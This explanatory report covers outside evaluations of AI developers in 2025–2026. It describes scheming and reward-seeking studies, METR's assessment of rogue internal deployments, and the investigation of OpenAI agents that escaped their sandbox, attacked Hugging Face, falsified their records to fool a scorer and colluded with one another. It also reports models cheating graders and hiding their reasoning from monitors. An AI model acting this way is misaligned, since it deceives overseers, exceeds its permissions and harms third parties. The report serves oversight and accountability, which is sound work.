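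The reduction in covert actions mostly lasted through later training. After the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini further on coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. It cited the principles in 66% of cases, down from 82%, and began to treat them a little more like suggestions.

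### How much of the fall is recognition of the test?

The training made both models more likely to write that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. Hobbhahn said a model could get the same low scores by learning never to deceive anyone or by learning to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behavior, the researchers edited o3's reasoning and let the model continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Awareness of being tested therefore reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them.

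These figures allow a rough check on how much awareness could explain. In the first experiment, the rate with awareness was about 54% of the rate without it, and in the second it was 75%. Suppose that o3 had gone from almost never recognizing a test to always recognizing one. Its 13% rate of covert actions would then have fallen to somewhere between 7% and 10%:

13% × 0.54 ≈ 7%

13% × 0.75 ≈ 10%

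The measured rate was 0.4%, so greater awareness of being tested cannot alone explain most of the fall. But the training could have strengthened the effect of that awareness by teaching the model to be scrupulously honest whenever it suspected a test. The experiments on o3's reasoning do not rule this out.

OpenAI's chat test is a reason to take that possibility seriously. In conversations representative of real use, such as a user asking for help with code, the training cut deception by only about half. OpenAI cautions that it measured deception differently in this test, so the two results are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but names awareness as one possible factor.

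Anti-scheming training was also not the main source of the models' awareness that they were being tested. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined snapshots from o3's original training. The share of alignment tests that the model explicitly recognized as tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. More recent OpenAI training runs showed a similar rise in reasoning about graders and oversight.

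The safety training that followed had uneven effects. In a test that pressed the model to falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the late snapshot and the released o3, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test of deliberate underperformance, both rates rose.

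Such reasoning was very rare in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI adopted the tests. Apollo ran 26 evaluations of covert and deceptive behavior on GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI refers readers of the joint study to GPT-5's system card for updated results. OpenAI also included the tests in a pilot in which AI companies evaluated one another's models.

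In April 2025, OpenAI also added deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards to its Preparedness Framework as research categories, and it describes this as part of its work on scheming. Apollo had already been reporting such behavior in OpenAI's models for months, so its reports may have contributed to the change. But OpenAI does not credit Apollo, and its announcement does not tie either category to a decision about releasing a model.

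There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the anti-scheming training in a model it released. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to admit its limits and to ask for clarification when a task is impossible or vague, but it does not connect this training to the principles in the joint study. In 2026 OpenAI reported reducing deception in another way, by mixing a small amount of data showing beneficial traits into a model's wider training.

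Later models' behavior does not settle the question. In November 2025, two months after the study came out, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied what it had done. By March 2026, it had found low rates of covert deception in GPT-5.4, comparable to those in the two models before it. Many changes in training could have produced those low rates, or the models could have become better at recognizing tests.

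OpenAI also had a good reason to hold back on using the method, since Apollo concluded that, as studied, it would not be sufficient for future models. The study influenced what OpenAI measured and researched, but it has no documented effect on a release or a safeguard. Even that influence is hard to separate from OpenAI's own interests, because OpenAI was already studying scheming and deliberative alignment was its own technique.

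### Whose approval the model seeks

The next joint study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examines why a model behaves well. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from a well-intentioned one only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

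Simply telling a model what the grader wants would not be a reliable test, because the model might disbelieve the claim or recognize the set-up. Instead, the researchers changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
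3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents had to give the grader a preference that conflicted with someone else's. In early trials with only one stated preference, models reasoned that if one authority wanted something, the others probably did too. A model that followed the grader might therefore only have been trying to help the user.

The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

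gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards the opposite)

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late snapshot from o3's training, both from before any safety training:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
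| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested the models on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

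To check that the method measured the right thing, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. It also gave a larger gap, 86 points instead of 33, for a version that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward.

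The snapshots came from before safety training, so the results do not show that the released o3 breaks promises this often. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents made the model more honest than usual, probably because all of them discussed honesty.

Still, the finding makes the earlier success harder to interpret, because training against deception may teach a model only that graders reward honesty in certain situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the anti-scheming training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. If models keep becoming more aware of their graders, this training may become less effective as developers' need for it grows.

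Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn this. An outsider testing the released o3 could not have seen how the behavior grew during training, or compared snapshots from before and after safety training. OpenAI published the results on its research blog in a joint post, in which the two organizations called for auditing snapshots for reward-seeking during training. Apollo had proposed much the same thing earlier that month. OpenAI did not commit in the post to letting outsiders do the auditing.

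### Why training might favor reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research examined which parts of training cause such behavior. Their Apollo Research paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes how different pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework against real training runs.

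The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical toy model, suggested the same hypothesis.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, the same trick can earn reward in only 10. A habit of guessing what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over the trick grows as the tasks become more varied.

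A developer might add variety to a model's training in the hope of teaching it general good conduct. The developer can use the framework to check whether the training is also teaching the model to please graders, and change the training before the model learns to do so. Influencing training this way would be more useful than a warning shortly before launch. But the work was only days old in early December, and no developer had announced a change because of it.

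### Collaborating and judging

Joint research lets an evaluator see how a model came to behave as it does and work on a remedy, which testing before release usually does not allow. In exchange, the evaluator gives up some independence.

Apollo helped design the anti-scheming training. If OpenAI used it to train a new model, Apollo might have to judge whether that model still deceived people, and a bad result would reflect badly on Apollo's own work. Rules for financial auditors generally bar a firm from auditing its own work for this reason.

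Apollo withheld the full details of its tests from Anthropic when it examined Claude Opus 4, but in the joint study OpenAI and Apollo shared both the training and the test data. Although nothing suggests that OpenAI trained later models on the tests, a good score is weaker evidence when the developer already has the tests.

Between the anti-scheming study and the reward-seeking study, Apollo assessed six OpenAI models before release and raised no objection to any of them in its published summaries. METR, which did not take part in the joint studies, also found limited danger in two of the six, so the lack of objections is not evidence of bias.

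The joint papers also report two unflattering findings about OpenAI, that its training made a model more willing to break promises for reward and that its best available technique left serious failures. OpenAI agreed to publish both. But a research paper about an older model harms a company much less than an objection to a product it is about to launch, so Apollo's freedom to publish these papers does not show that it would be as free, or as willing, to object to a launch.

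The conflict is hard to avoid because evaluators need access to some training in order to learn how to assess it. In its July 2026 proposal for outside assessments of training runs, Apollo Research argued that nobody has reason to trust a developer's own conclusion about scheming, since the evidence is secret. It also argued that evaluators and developers would have to develop the methods together, starting with small research projects on old training runs or limited portions of data. The same organization would therefore collaborate with a developer before judging its training. Developers could reduce the conflict by having one evaluator help with a remedy and another test the result, and evaluators could keep some tests private.

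OpenAI and Apollo have since moved from research toward assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, and described this as building on the joint studies. They are to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can reveal such behavior, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

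Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed Apollo's safety pilot with OpenAI and three similar agreements, but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Years of joint work had led to Apollo working in OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI still controlled what Apollo could see.

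## METR's 2026 assessment of four developers' internal models

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the most capable AI models their own staff were using. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the period from 16 February to 16 March.

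The idea for this assessment came from METR's GPT-5 evaluation. In late 2025, METR set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

### Why METR assessed companies

An evaluator can test a model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. What the model could do without being caught or stopped depends on which permissions the company's employees give their agents, whether anyone checks the agents' work, and how quickly staff could shut the agents down. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that evaluators who test only the model miss a third of the problem.

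METR also stopped tying its work to public releases. This avoids the main difficulty with its earlier evaluations, which was that results could come too late to affect a launch. But it also means that developers aren't holding off on a decision until they get the results. The companies were already using agents internally when METR began, and the public report appeared 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so the situation might already have changed by the time the public read about it.

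### From questionnaire to public report

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR led the project. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate the agreements and puts the final report at more than 300 pages. The process had six main steps:

1. METR worked out what argument it wanted to make about risk and wrote a questionnaire to collect the facts it needed.
2. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was moving.
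3. METR tested these models and some public ones.
4. METR wrote a private report for each developer.
5. Each developer decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could ask METR to leave out the rest or make them anonymous.
6. METR wrote the public report and sent the developers a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

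Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that every question in METR's questionnaire needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk. METR could ask whether models reasoned in some form other than English, but it couldn't ask a developer to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

For several months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of the evidence, because the developers could still redact anything they had shared. When Cotra's group could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up. The process was therefore better at checking dangers METR already had in mind than at finding others.

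### Silent exit

Any developer could have left the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part, until it approved some of its non-public information for publication. METR calls this option silent exit. METR wrote the private reports before this approval, so a developer could have read METR's view of its risks and then withdrawn.

Silent exit could bias the public report because the developers with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents could build a rogue deployment that is hard to shut down at 20% of developers. Half of those developers leave after reading their private reports, and all the others stay. The developers with the serious problem then make up only 11% of those in the public report:

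(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers also cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. Even a developer that stays can use the option to withdraw as leverage, because METR knows the developer could leave over a disputed passage. But some developers might have refused to join without that option.

### What METR concluded

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR later explained that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. As an example of a small deployment's scale, Wiblin reports that agents at Anthropic might have found enough unwatched computing power to run about one copy of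 a frontier model.

The evidence about means came partly from six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best where progress is easy to check, and could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last. In an example Wiblin gives of poor judgment in ordinary work, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of its four runs.

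METR assessed motive mainly from what agents had done. Secure AI Now, a group that wants Congress to make outside assessment mandatory, reports in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that METR documented 44 incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, deceiving people, or both. On the hardest tasks, 16% of agents' successful runs involved cheating. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

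The step from cheating to a rogue deployment is the most speculative part of the argument. An agent that has learned to finish tasks by any available means might take extra computing power if it ran short. Wiblin describes a mild case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular AI model but found that the account had run out of credit. Claude noted that the grader would check only the output, and used a free model it found online instead.

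Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Secure AI Now describes the difference between cheating on a task and subverting oversight as one of capability. Motive may also differ, since an agent that cuts corners to finish a job might not want anything beyond finishing it.

As for opportunity, agents often had permissions comparable to human employees', and METR knew of no developer that strictly required humans to oversee the agents' actions. The developers' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but tests showed that the systems varied in quality and could fail.

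### Developers' statements and METR's tests

Some of the evidence was only self-reported by the developers. The table lists statements reported by METR, Cotra and Secure AI Now alongside evidence METR gathered itself.

| Subject | Developers' statements | METR's own evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much work agents do | AI writes a large share of Anthropic's code, assists almost all coding at Google and is part of daily research at OpenAI | Benchmarks and open-ended challenges |
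| How agents misbehave | Incidents that developers reported privately | Cheating in METR's own tests |
| Whether models need to write out their reasoning | None of the four used designs that let models reason at length in a form other than words | Four benchmarks on which models worked without written reasoning |
| Whether the written reasoning is honest | They did not intentionally train it to look legible | Experiments on how misleading it can be |

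The statements about reasoning matter most, because METR partly relies on them for its view that humans or other AI systems can usefully monitor that reasoning. METR had to take the developers' word about training, as it did with OpenAI's checklist for GPT-5.

### Concessions to the developers

METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with developers and that this affected the pilot. This dependence was a reason for offering silent exit, and it made METR less willing to contest redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a developer. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies' capabilities or safety. The developers also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not always flag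 these removals because it judged that they made little difference to its conclusions.

METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions. It had more editorial independence than in earlier work because no developer had the right to approve the public report. METR said the unflattering claims it dropped were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

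Outsiders cannot check these judgments without the private reports. But the concessions weaken the reassuring half of METR's conclusion more than the other half. Developers would mostly want to remove signs of danger, and METR found small rogue deployments plausible despite any such pressure. Its finding that agents could not make these deployments highly robust is easier to doubt, because a developer with contrary evidence would have had the strongest reason to redact it or leave the assessment. METR's tests of public models reduce this doubt, since no developer could withhold those models' failures.

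### What the developers did next

The best-documented changes were at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring. Wiblin reports that Anthropic was patching problems as they came up, including one within a day of its discovery. These repairs are good evidence that an outsider influenced safeguards on internal deployment, although Anthropic's own staff might have found the same problems later.

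However, the repairs cannot be credited to the four-company assessment. An Anthropic employee had initiated the monitoring test separately, and METR published the results on 26 March, 54 days before the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR hoped to do similar work with other companies, and in October it published the results of a three-week test it had run with Redwood Research at OpenAI. By then OpenAI's agents had been involved in a serious security incident, so OpenAI had another reason to agree to the test.

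The assessment's clearest effect was on disclosure. All four developers shared non-public information with METR and let METR publish some of it. The pilot extended METR's work to Google and Meta. It also informed the public about internal deployment, which system cards for released models often cover only partly.

There is no public evidence that the report led any of the four developers to delay a model or restrict what its internal agents could do. OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as a response to a wave of incidents involving misaligned agents. The incidents seem to have influenced the developers more than METR's warning that such incidents were plausible.

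METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 with any willing developers, and it now lists a second one covering August to October. This is METR's own commitment, and it still needed developers to agree again. By October, Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without joining another shared assessment.

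### What four companies' consent adds

METR had more freedom to publish its joint report than it has had in some of its work with a single developer. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of the company's research speed.

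Including several developers in an assessment may reduce each one's power over the result. METR could have gone ahead with three companies if one of the four had withdrawn, whereas an evaluator assessing a single developer would have nothing to publish if that developer withdrew. An evaluator working with several developers can also publish a sensitive fact without revealing which company it came from, which it couldn't do if only one developer took part.

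This anonymity also protects developers from pressure to improve, because customers and lawmakers can't press the company with the weakest safeguards if they don't know which one it is. Wiblin compared one safeguard across the companies by name. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and he knew of none at Meta. A joint conclusion lets each company assume that the others are the problem, while a comparison like Wiblin's gives a developer something specific to fix.

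An assessment of a single developer can go deeper. The METR researcher at Anthropic could experiment on the company's own systems for three weeks and follow up on what he found, while the joint pilot relied heavily on prepared questions and vetted answers. METR would need four teams and four agreements to get the same depth at four companies.

But work inside one company does little to help its competitors unless the evaluator can publish the details. Cotra points out that developers find it socially and legally difficult to share safety practices privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a practice. The pilot gave all four developers the same public account of the risk, but each could withhold details that the other three could have used.

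## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about seven weeks after METR's *Frontier Risk Report* called small rogue deployments plausible, agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* explains that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work offline, but they found unauthorized ways to communicate, reached the internet, and got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI had discovered its own part in the attack when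 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### From a proposal to an invitation

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate incidents like this. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote) and interview staff. The investigators would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

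The day after METR proposed an investigation, OpenAI agreed to a narrower one and announced it in an update to its original disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work in OpenAI's offices that evening, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The quick agreement suggests that the two sides had already been talking, so METR's proposal alone probably did not prompt the invitation.

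The team planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report, which the team had not seen beforehand.

### What the team found

The investigators published their own account of what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

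Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the benchmark's creators had included flawed tasks by mistake. These agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

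The agents also cooperated more than their instructions explained. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own chances of passing. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack gained momentum, more than 90% quickly joined it, even though they recognized it was outside their tasks. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain the cooperation, but the team had no mandate to look into it.

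In about 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test of the technique, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The team could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts it supplied dated from 7 July or later. This left out agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had itself described in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then.

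It limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The questions it left out are the ones that bear most on what a developer should do next:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
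- how the behavior arose in training, and what could correct it;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report to OpenAI. The team paraphrased others. In response to OpenAI's comments, the team also changed the public report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

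METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $67,000 for each day on site. It needed the credits because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in the time. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied without its usual cyber filters, to do much of the reading.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarized an agent's deceptive use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the model's judgment for much of the work, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They had no access to the prototype, which ran about 95% of the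 agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

### Two return visits

The investigators got OpenAI to give them better evidence. On their first visit, they worked from about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later explained that it had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample could not show how many agents had found the message board but not attacked Hugging Face.

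In its first report to OpenAI, the team raised questions about how the company had built its datasets, and OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August. In its second report, the team noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back again on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check the coverage, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also raised the team's text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

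These changes meet most of the tests for influence. The investigators pointed out a gap, OpenAI acted on it before publication, and METR recorded the sequence with dates. OpenAI might have assembled the broader dataset for its own purposes, but would have had little reason to show it to outsiders who had not asked.

The investigation also affected what OpenAI wrote, though nobody has said how much. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis" but does not name anything that changed. It credits other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping to identify updates to OpenAI's technology and procedures, which METR had no mandate to comment on.

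OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most damaging facts about its conduct. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report showed that before the attack it had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI may have been more candid because outsiders were about to publish, but there is no direct evidence of that.

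### How independent was it?

Two weeks after the reports came out, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI appeared to have limited the audit. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the audit's terms and provided data covering only one week. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and whether it had given them data about that website.

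If the posts are genuine, the agents' activity was much wider than the events METR examined. METR had already mentioned in its report that agents also communicated through other services, and that several researchers had described a general tendency to set up such boards since at least May, but it had no authority to follow those leads. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

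Critics also objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI, which controlled the investigation's scope, could edit the report, and will decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident.

METR accepted much of this in a footnote. As in the four-company assessment, it acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with developers. It said it had also been aware during the work that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that these considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It still stood by its substantive claims. It also defended the arrangement, which it thought set a strong precedent, because OpenAI had let researchers in during its own investigation, answered their questions and shared over a thousand transcripts that the company attested were unredacted.

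METR's defense is convincing for the findings about the agents, which are detailed and embarrassing to OpenAI. It doesn't cover the company's conduct, because METR had agreed not to examine it. Outsiders still have to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn why its safeguards failed or whether the repairs will work.

The investigation did not visibly make OpenAI more cautious about its next release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the reports. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Researchers OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation were among those who warned that technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder.

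### Effects of the attack and effects of the investigation

In the months after the attack, developers made several promises about slowing down and outside access, some of them too early to be a response to METR's findings. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, the day before METR's team arrived at OpenAI and 29 days before METR published. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

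Even the attack's contribution to the letter is uncertain. OpenAI had disclosed its responsibility a week earlier, but the letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, focuses on a different concern, that companies may be close to automating AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman on the need to pace development and reports that he said OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. This suggests the letter had support within the industry that did not depend on any outside evaluator.

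On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

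Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find an incident that its own review had missed, before METR had examined anything. This is one of the best-documented effects any outside evaluator has had on a developer. Anthropic reported the connection itself, although doing so exposed a flaw in its earlier search. It might have found the missing transcripts later without METR, but it had already published its first account without them.

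In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The terms were broader than those at OpenAI:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | Nearly all from a single week | Includes some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
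| Findings | Published 26 August 2026 | None among METR's listed updates through 5 November 2026 |

The difference looks like a response to the complaints about OpenAI's terms, but Anthropic may have decided on an investigation before METR published its findings about OpenAI, since it was already gathering transcripts for METR in August. The need to explain its own incidents would have been reason enough, as would the example of a competitor that had just given METR access.

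Anthropic also revised its account of the incidents before METR reported. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless in pursuing its tasks. The correction cannot be attributed to METR, but Anthropic's July explanation had been too favorable to its model, which supports having someone else examine a developer's first explanation.

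Broader pledges followed in the same month. Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outsiders. In explaining its approach, Anthropic said that stronger models need harder risk assessments and that it cannot publish all the relevant evidence itself. It did not mention the investigation at OpenAI as a reason. The attack and METR's report both came before these pledges, so the timing cannot separate their effects. The attack alone would have created strong pressure for outside scrutiny, and there would have been no METR report without it.

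METR's work had a clearer effect on what lawmakers knew. Blumenthal's letter cites METR's report in describing how the agents coordinated and tried to avoid detection. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about the attack, similar patterns across the industry and how to anticipate further incidents. Without METR, senators could have learned much of this from OpenAI, but they would have had only the company's account.

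### METR's October terms and the pledges in practice

In a statement dated 14 October, METR set out general terms for its work with developers, including a right to disclose redactions and their importance. This addressed a problem at OpenAI, where the team had to negotiate the wording that described each redaction. METR used the right at Anthropic in November.

METR also has a proposal for what developers should let it examine and publish. It covers three subjects:

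- alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
- control: whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- research acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the growth of the developer's capabilities.

The first two would restore much of what OpenAI had excluded in July, including the effect of training and the strength of safeguards. OpenAI did allow some scrutiny of its safeguards that autumn, through the three-week test of its internal monitoring. METR reported on 22 October that the test had found several new vulnerabilities.

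By early December 2026, developers had carried out the autumn's commitments to different degrees:

| Commitment | State by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: stronger outside assessment | Started. A METR team began receiving employee-like access in October and published a study on 5 November |
| Anthropic: METR investigation of four incidents | Agreement signed, but no published findings in METR's updates through 5 November |
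| White House accord: work with outside evaluators | Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture |
| OpenAI: employee-level access | Partly carried out, through Apollo's disputed pilot and three similar agreements |

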